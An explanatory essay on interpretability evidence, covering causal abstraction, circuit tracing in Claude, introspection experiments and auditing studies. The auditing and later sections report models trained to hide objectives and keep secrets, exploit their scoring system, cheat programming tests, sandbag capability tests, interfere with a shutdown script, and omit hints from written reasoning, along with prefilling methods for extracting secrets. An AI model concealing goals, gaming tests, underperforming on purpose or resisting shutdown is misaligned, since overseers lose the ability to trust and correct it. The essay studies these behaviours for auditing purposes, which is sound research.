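The network calculates A − B + C + D and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. When exactly one input is on, A − B and C + D are both 1. Otherwise both are 0. One experimenter can therefore remove C and D, find that every answer is still right, and conclude that the network checks for "at least one but not both". Another can remove A and B and conclude that it checks for each single input separately. More trials of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, as with the behavioural twins in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Here, though, the network contains both circuits, and each experimenter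 has mistaken half of the mechanism for the whole. Looking for every circuit that gives the right answers on its own, instead of stopping at the first, would reveal the mistake.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues found a more general problem with causal abstraction. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated.

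The earlier example with three numbers, where S is the sum of the first two, helps to explain how this is possible. Suppose the network doesn't compute S at all, but its activations still differ for every input. A complicated enough connection could then do the following:

1. It recognises from the activations that the input is 1, 2 and 3.
2. It looks up S, which is 3, and replaces it with 11 from the other input.
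3. It works out that the new answer should be 11 + 3 = 14.
4. It puts the network into any state that makes the later layers answer 14.

The swap succeeds only because of the connection. Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. With a flexible enough connection, language models with random weights passed every swap for an algorithm that completes the sentences about Mary and John, even though the models couldn't complete them correctly.

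The test becomes informative again if researchers restrict the connection, usually by requiring it to be linear. But this assumes that the network stores the information linearly, which may be false. For example, a linear connection would miss the colour of an Othello disc in a network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs". Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers can at least compare the result with one from an untrained network, which shows whether the connection is flexible enough to succeed even when the network has learned nothing.

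### Methods tested on a known machine

In most of these disputes, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by studying the MOS 6502, a computer chip that engineers fully understand. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, and analysed it with standard neuroscience methods.

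One method was to disable transistors one at a time. Some were necessary for one game but not the others. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because it does something much more basic, such as helping to add two numbers, that only that game needed. The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in controlling it. The methods found real patterns in the data, but they did not reveal how the chip processes information.

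Jonas and Kording were mostly exploring the data, not testing a particular explanation. Someone who already suspected that a group of transistors added numbers could have tested this by changing the group's inputs and predicting the sum. Jonas and Kording's result is therefore more a reason to be cautious about inferring mechanisms from patterns found through exploration than a reason to doubt tests like the interchange interventions.

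### Standards for a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network, and an explanatorily faithful one also has intermediate steps that match the network's activations, layer by layer. They add that a mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable. Their standard assumes that there is an underlying explanation for researchers to find, which they hold is unique. The results of Méloux and colleagues make uniqueness doubtful, at least for explanations that only have to pass the usual tests.

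A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), draws on the philosophy of science for qualities that make one explanation better than another. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly accurate and explain nothing. A good explanation should also be simple, and precise enough to exclude many possible results. The paper favours compact proofs partly because they reward all three qualities. It also cites the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would spoil their fit to the evidence.

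The coset account was too imprecise. It correctly described when a unit's two numbers cancel, but many other choices of numbers would have cancelled in the same cases, and some would have made the network fail. David Wu's account of KataGo is vague in its broad form, since a shortage of ring positions could lead to almost any error. The narrower version, the relay of counts, is much harder to vary because it predicts where on the ring the double count should first appear.

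## Comparing the two kinds of evidence in language models

Unlike a Go engine, a language model can answer questions about how it works. Its answers are outputs like any other, so they are black-box evidence even though they describe the model's inner workings. Researchers have to compare them with the model's activations to find out whether they are true.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, in place of its neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, through to the answer.

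The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model. The replacement model copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them, and it needs corrections that nobody can interpret. The researchers therefore test a diagram by changing the same features in the original model.

For 36 + 59, the diagram has two paths that run in parallel:

1. **Rough size.** Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
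2. **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and then to "the sum ends in 5".

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough path can be off by several units without changing the answer, since 95 is the closest such number to anything between 90 and 100.

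When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process that didn't have to match those explanations.

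The model's explanation is partly right, because one path does combine the 6 and the 9. The carried 1 is the doubtful part.

#### What the intervention tested

The paper intervened on addition in a prompt that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to choose the last digit of the year.

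But this result does not count against carrying, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1, so the school method predicts 1998 too. A better test would replace "6 and 9" with a pair that needs no carry, such as "1 and 2", while the model adds 36 and 59. If the model took its carry from this feature, it would lose the carry and answer 83. If it used the two paths, it would answer 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3.

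The case against the carried 1 therefore rests mainly on the diagram, which accounts for the answer without it. That is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because the diagram is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. (*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method in full.)

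### Planning a rhyme

Researchers' own guesses about a model's internals can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because the model learned to predict one word at a time, they had expected it to write most of the line without planning its ending, then pick a last word that rhymed and made sense.

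They tested whether the model uses these features in several ways:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead.
- When they injected "green", a planned word from another poem, the last word changed only if they made the change at the line break. The same change at other positions had no effect.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

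The last result is evidence of planning because the rest of the line changed along with the target word. A line about books stacked to the ceiling became one about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", so "rabbit" must have influenced the model's output several words before it appeared. The appearance of "rabbit" alone would be weaker evidence, since strengthening a word's feature could simply make the model more likely to write that word.

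The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise the others, or it may plan them in ways the researchers' features did not capture. A reader could not tell from the finished poems whether the model had planned them, because planning and improvising can produce the same couplet. Black-box tests could still provide some evidence, for example by checking whether the early words of a line already depend on the rhyme it needs. But such tests would not have revealed that the plan forms at the line break, or that the model had represented "habit" as a possible rhyme.

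### Whether models can report their internal states

The addition case shows that a model can be wrong about its own workings, but it is one case, and some reports might be better. Researchers have recently tested this by changing a model's activations and asking it what it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection:

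1. Record the model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtract its activations on a control text. The difference is a direction that stands for "all caps".
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the direction to the activations in some trials and leave them alone in others.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It hadn't yet written anything that might have revealed the concept, so it wasn't inferring the concept from its own words. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength, more often than the other models tested.

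An injected direction for "love" makes a model more likely to write the word "love", so it may correctly answer what it is thinking about without registering anything about its own state. Answering whether it notices an unexpected thought requires a further step. Trials without an injection are also needed, because a model that always answered "yes" would otherwise appear to detect every injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt stating that half of the trials are controls.

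In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the direction for "bread" into the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. A self-report can therefore depend on a model's earlier activations and still be false, as this one was, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

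#### Privileged access

People can know they are hungry without observing their own behavior, which philosophers call privileged access. A model's report about itself is of special interest only if the model has something like this access, because otherwise an outsider with the same text could do as well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example of a correct report that probably didn't depend on such access. Comsa and Shanahan had found that a language model could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, after writing a sentence. But a different model can identify the temperature equally well from the same prompt and sentence, so the first model probably relied on how odd its writing looked.

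Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same weakness in two other tests. In one, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they could not reliably tell it apart from changes to the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were probably detecting that something was unusual, not that someone had changed their internal state.

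This suggests that in Lindsey's experiment too, a general sense that something is unusual could have produced the "yes", and the injected direction could then have pushed the model towards naming the right concept. Lindsey accepts that he did not directly show that the models represent their own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changes the activations while keeping the visible text the same, and finds that the model's reports change too. It favours the interpretation that the model processes information about its own state before it answers. The experiment is good evidence that the reports depend on the activations, which was already the best-supported part of Lindsey's claim.

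Other results are equally divided. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which surveys this work, cites a finding that a model trained to predict its own behaviour does so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. It also cites a study of judgements about language in which a model's reports about itself had an advantage largely because similar models behave similarly. van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence for privileged access mixed. Even the favourable results give little reason to trust an unchecked report, since the best models missed about four out of five injected concepts under the best conditions.

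### Tests in which researchers planted the answer

Black-box and mechanistic methods are hard to compare when nobody knows the right answer, so several groups have trained a secret into a model and measured which methods find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know about this training looked for anything worrying about the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

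The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result doesn't show that internal access made the difference. They used sparse autoencoders and carefully chosen prompts, but they also searched the training data, which can reveal an objective without any reading of activations. A fair comparison would need a team with the data but not the weights, and another with the weights but not the data. Only one team was in the black-box condition, so its failure might also have been bad luck.

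#### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave both kinds of method to the same investigator. They trained three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word.
- One follows an extra instruction that arrives in an encoded form, and never reveals what it is.
- One gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

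The investigator, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeper and whatever a method had extracted.

The most effective methods were black-box. In prefilling, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They can also have the model write the user's next message, since it may have learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Almost no method worked well on direct questions about the secret word, although prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

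The mechanistic methods also helped, but less. One was the logit lens, which skips the later layers to read a middle layer's prediction, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of the secret-word models, the logit lens showed a clear peak for the word "smile" around layers 30 to 37 while a model was giving hints. Cywiński and colleagues explain that such methods do worse when someone asks for the secret directly because the model can refuse without using the secret, which may therefore not appear in its activations.

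The ranking also depends on how the researchers trained the models. In an earlier draft, the training data for the secret word and the user's gender contained no unrelated conversations. As a result, the models' activations were always biased towards the secret, which made the mechanistic methods unrealistically good at finding the word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat.

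#### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour they trained four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess, for 56 models in total. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It did this 16 times for every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

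Some of the tools use a helper, a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the investigator:

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
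| Steering the model towards honesty | Mechanistic | 22.3% |

The other mechanistic tools did better than honesty steering, but none matched the best black-box tools. Their value depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confession, the five mechanistic tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points. In models trained on examples of the behaviour and given the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

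Black-box evidence looks better in the table than it probably is. Without a helper, the three black-box tools were no better than chat, so the improvement came from the variety of prompts. Several of the mechanistic tools instead read activations from 50 generic prompts. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Generic prompts would rarely trigger it, and no mechanistic tool helped find it. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. Reading activations on those invented messages might have revealed the behaviour too.

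The investigator also made poor use of what the mechanistic tools found. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about coding. Honesty steering did active harm, because the steered models often confessed to faults that they didn't have. (This is a further reason to distrust self-reports, even ones that researchers obtain by changing activations.)

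Mechanistic tools clearly helped uncover one model's opposition to AI regulation, but internal access was not necessary. Ordinary chat uncovered it in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14. Black-box prefilling with a helper reached 15.

#### Planted secrets and learned ones

A common objection to all these results is that planted answers may be easier to find than anything a model learns in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this, citing evidence that such narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations. Cywiński and colleagues likewise expect that naturally arising secrets may be spread more widely through the network.

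This objection mostly weakens the case for mechanistic methods, because they detect concentrated traces. But planting a behaviour can also make black-box methods look better. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can be made to reproduce such documents, and having the model continue raw text worked best on models trained this way, at 86.6% and 82.6%. A model that had picked up the behaviour gradually would have no such documents to reproduce.

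All these tests also have a narrower aim than the Go and chess studies did. The investigator has to identify the secret but doesn't have to explain how the model stores or uses it, so a method can succeed without supporting any claim about an algorithm.

### When outside evidence is enough

People's questions are often about how a model behaves, and a good experiment on its inputs may settle them. In 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut down their computer before they had finished a set of maths problems. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

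Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, looked for a simpler cause in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model had instructions to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, but they didn't make clear which mattered more. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task. When the researchers reworded the instructions to state that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped interfering. The same change also stopped the interference in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

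Clarifying the instructions is an input edit, like changing one stone on a Go board. It shows that the interference depended on how the instructions ranked the two demands. If a strong drive to survive had caused the interference, clearer instructions should not have eliminated it. The results still fit a weak drive that gives way to clear instructions, and only evidence from inside the models could distinguish that from no drive at all. But the behavioral evidence is enough to show that clearer instructions stop the interference in this setting.

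In the position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue more generally that researchers should study AI agents as they study animals and people, by varying the surroundings and observing how the agents' behavior changes. They mainly criticize scores that record only success, rather than interpretability. Suppose two agents are asked to fix a bug and both pass every test, one by correcting the fault and the other by writing special cases for the tests. They would get the same score, but comparing their edits would show the difference.

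They regard mechanistic work as complementary. They write that it can support strong claims about causes inside a system, but that its findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across tasks. This seems right for the evidence so far. Knowing that Claude plans "rabbit" at a line break reveals little about whether it plans when it writes a contract. A test on contracts would be more useful, even without examining activations.

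The argument is limited because behavioural twins would pass every such test alike. Santos-Grueiro also warns that a model that can recognise tests might behave well only during them. As a practical example, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

### Written reasoning

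Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is output, so someone who only reads it has black-box evidence. But the model also uses the text as input for everything it writes afterwards, so the text is also an intermediate step in the computation, which an experimenter can change without access to the activations.

Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 in writing and notes that it carries 1. The experimenter changes the 1 to a 0 and lets the model continue. If the answer becomes 85, the model was using the written carry. If it stays at 95, the model got the answer some other way, and the written carry had no effect on it. This is similar to activation patching, except that the experimenter doesn't need a probe to find out what the changed state represents.

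Written reasoning can still leave out what matters most, because the model does a great deal of computing between one word and the next. Van Duijn and colleagues treat written reasoning as a form of self-report and describe experiments in which researchers planted a hint to the answer in a question. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The researchers could establish that the models used the hints without examining their internals, by comparing answers with and without the hint.

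How much the text reveals may also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

It is safest to treat written reasoning as a source of guesses to test in another way. Rajamanoharan and Nanda got their idea about the shutdown from what Gemini wrote, but their evidence was the change in its behaviour when they reworded the instructions. That evidence would hold even if the written reasoning had been misleading.
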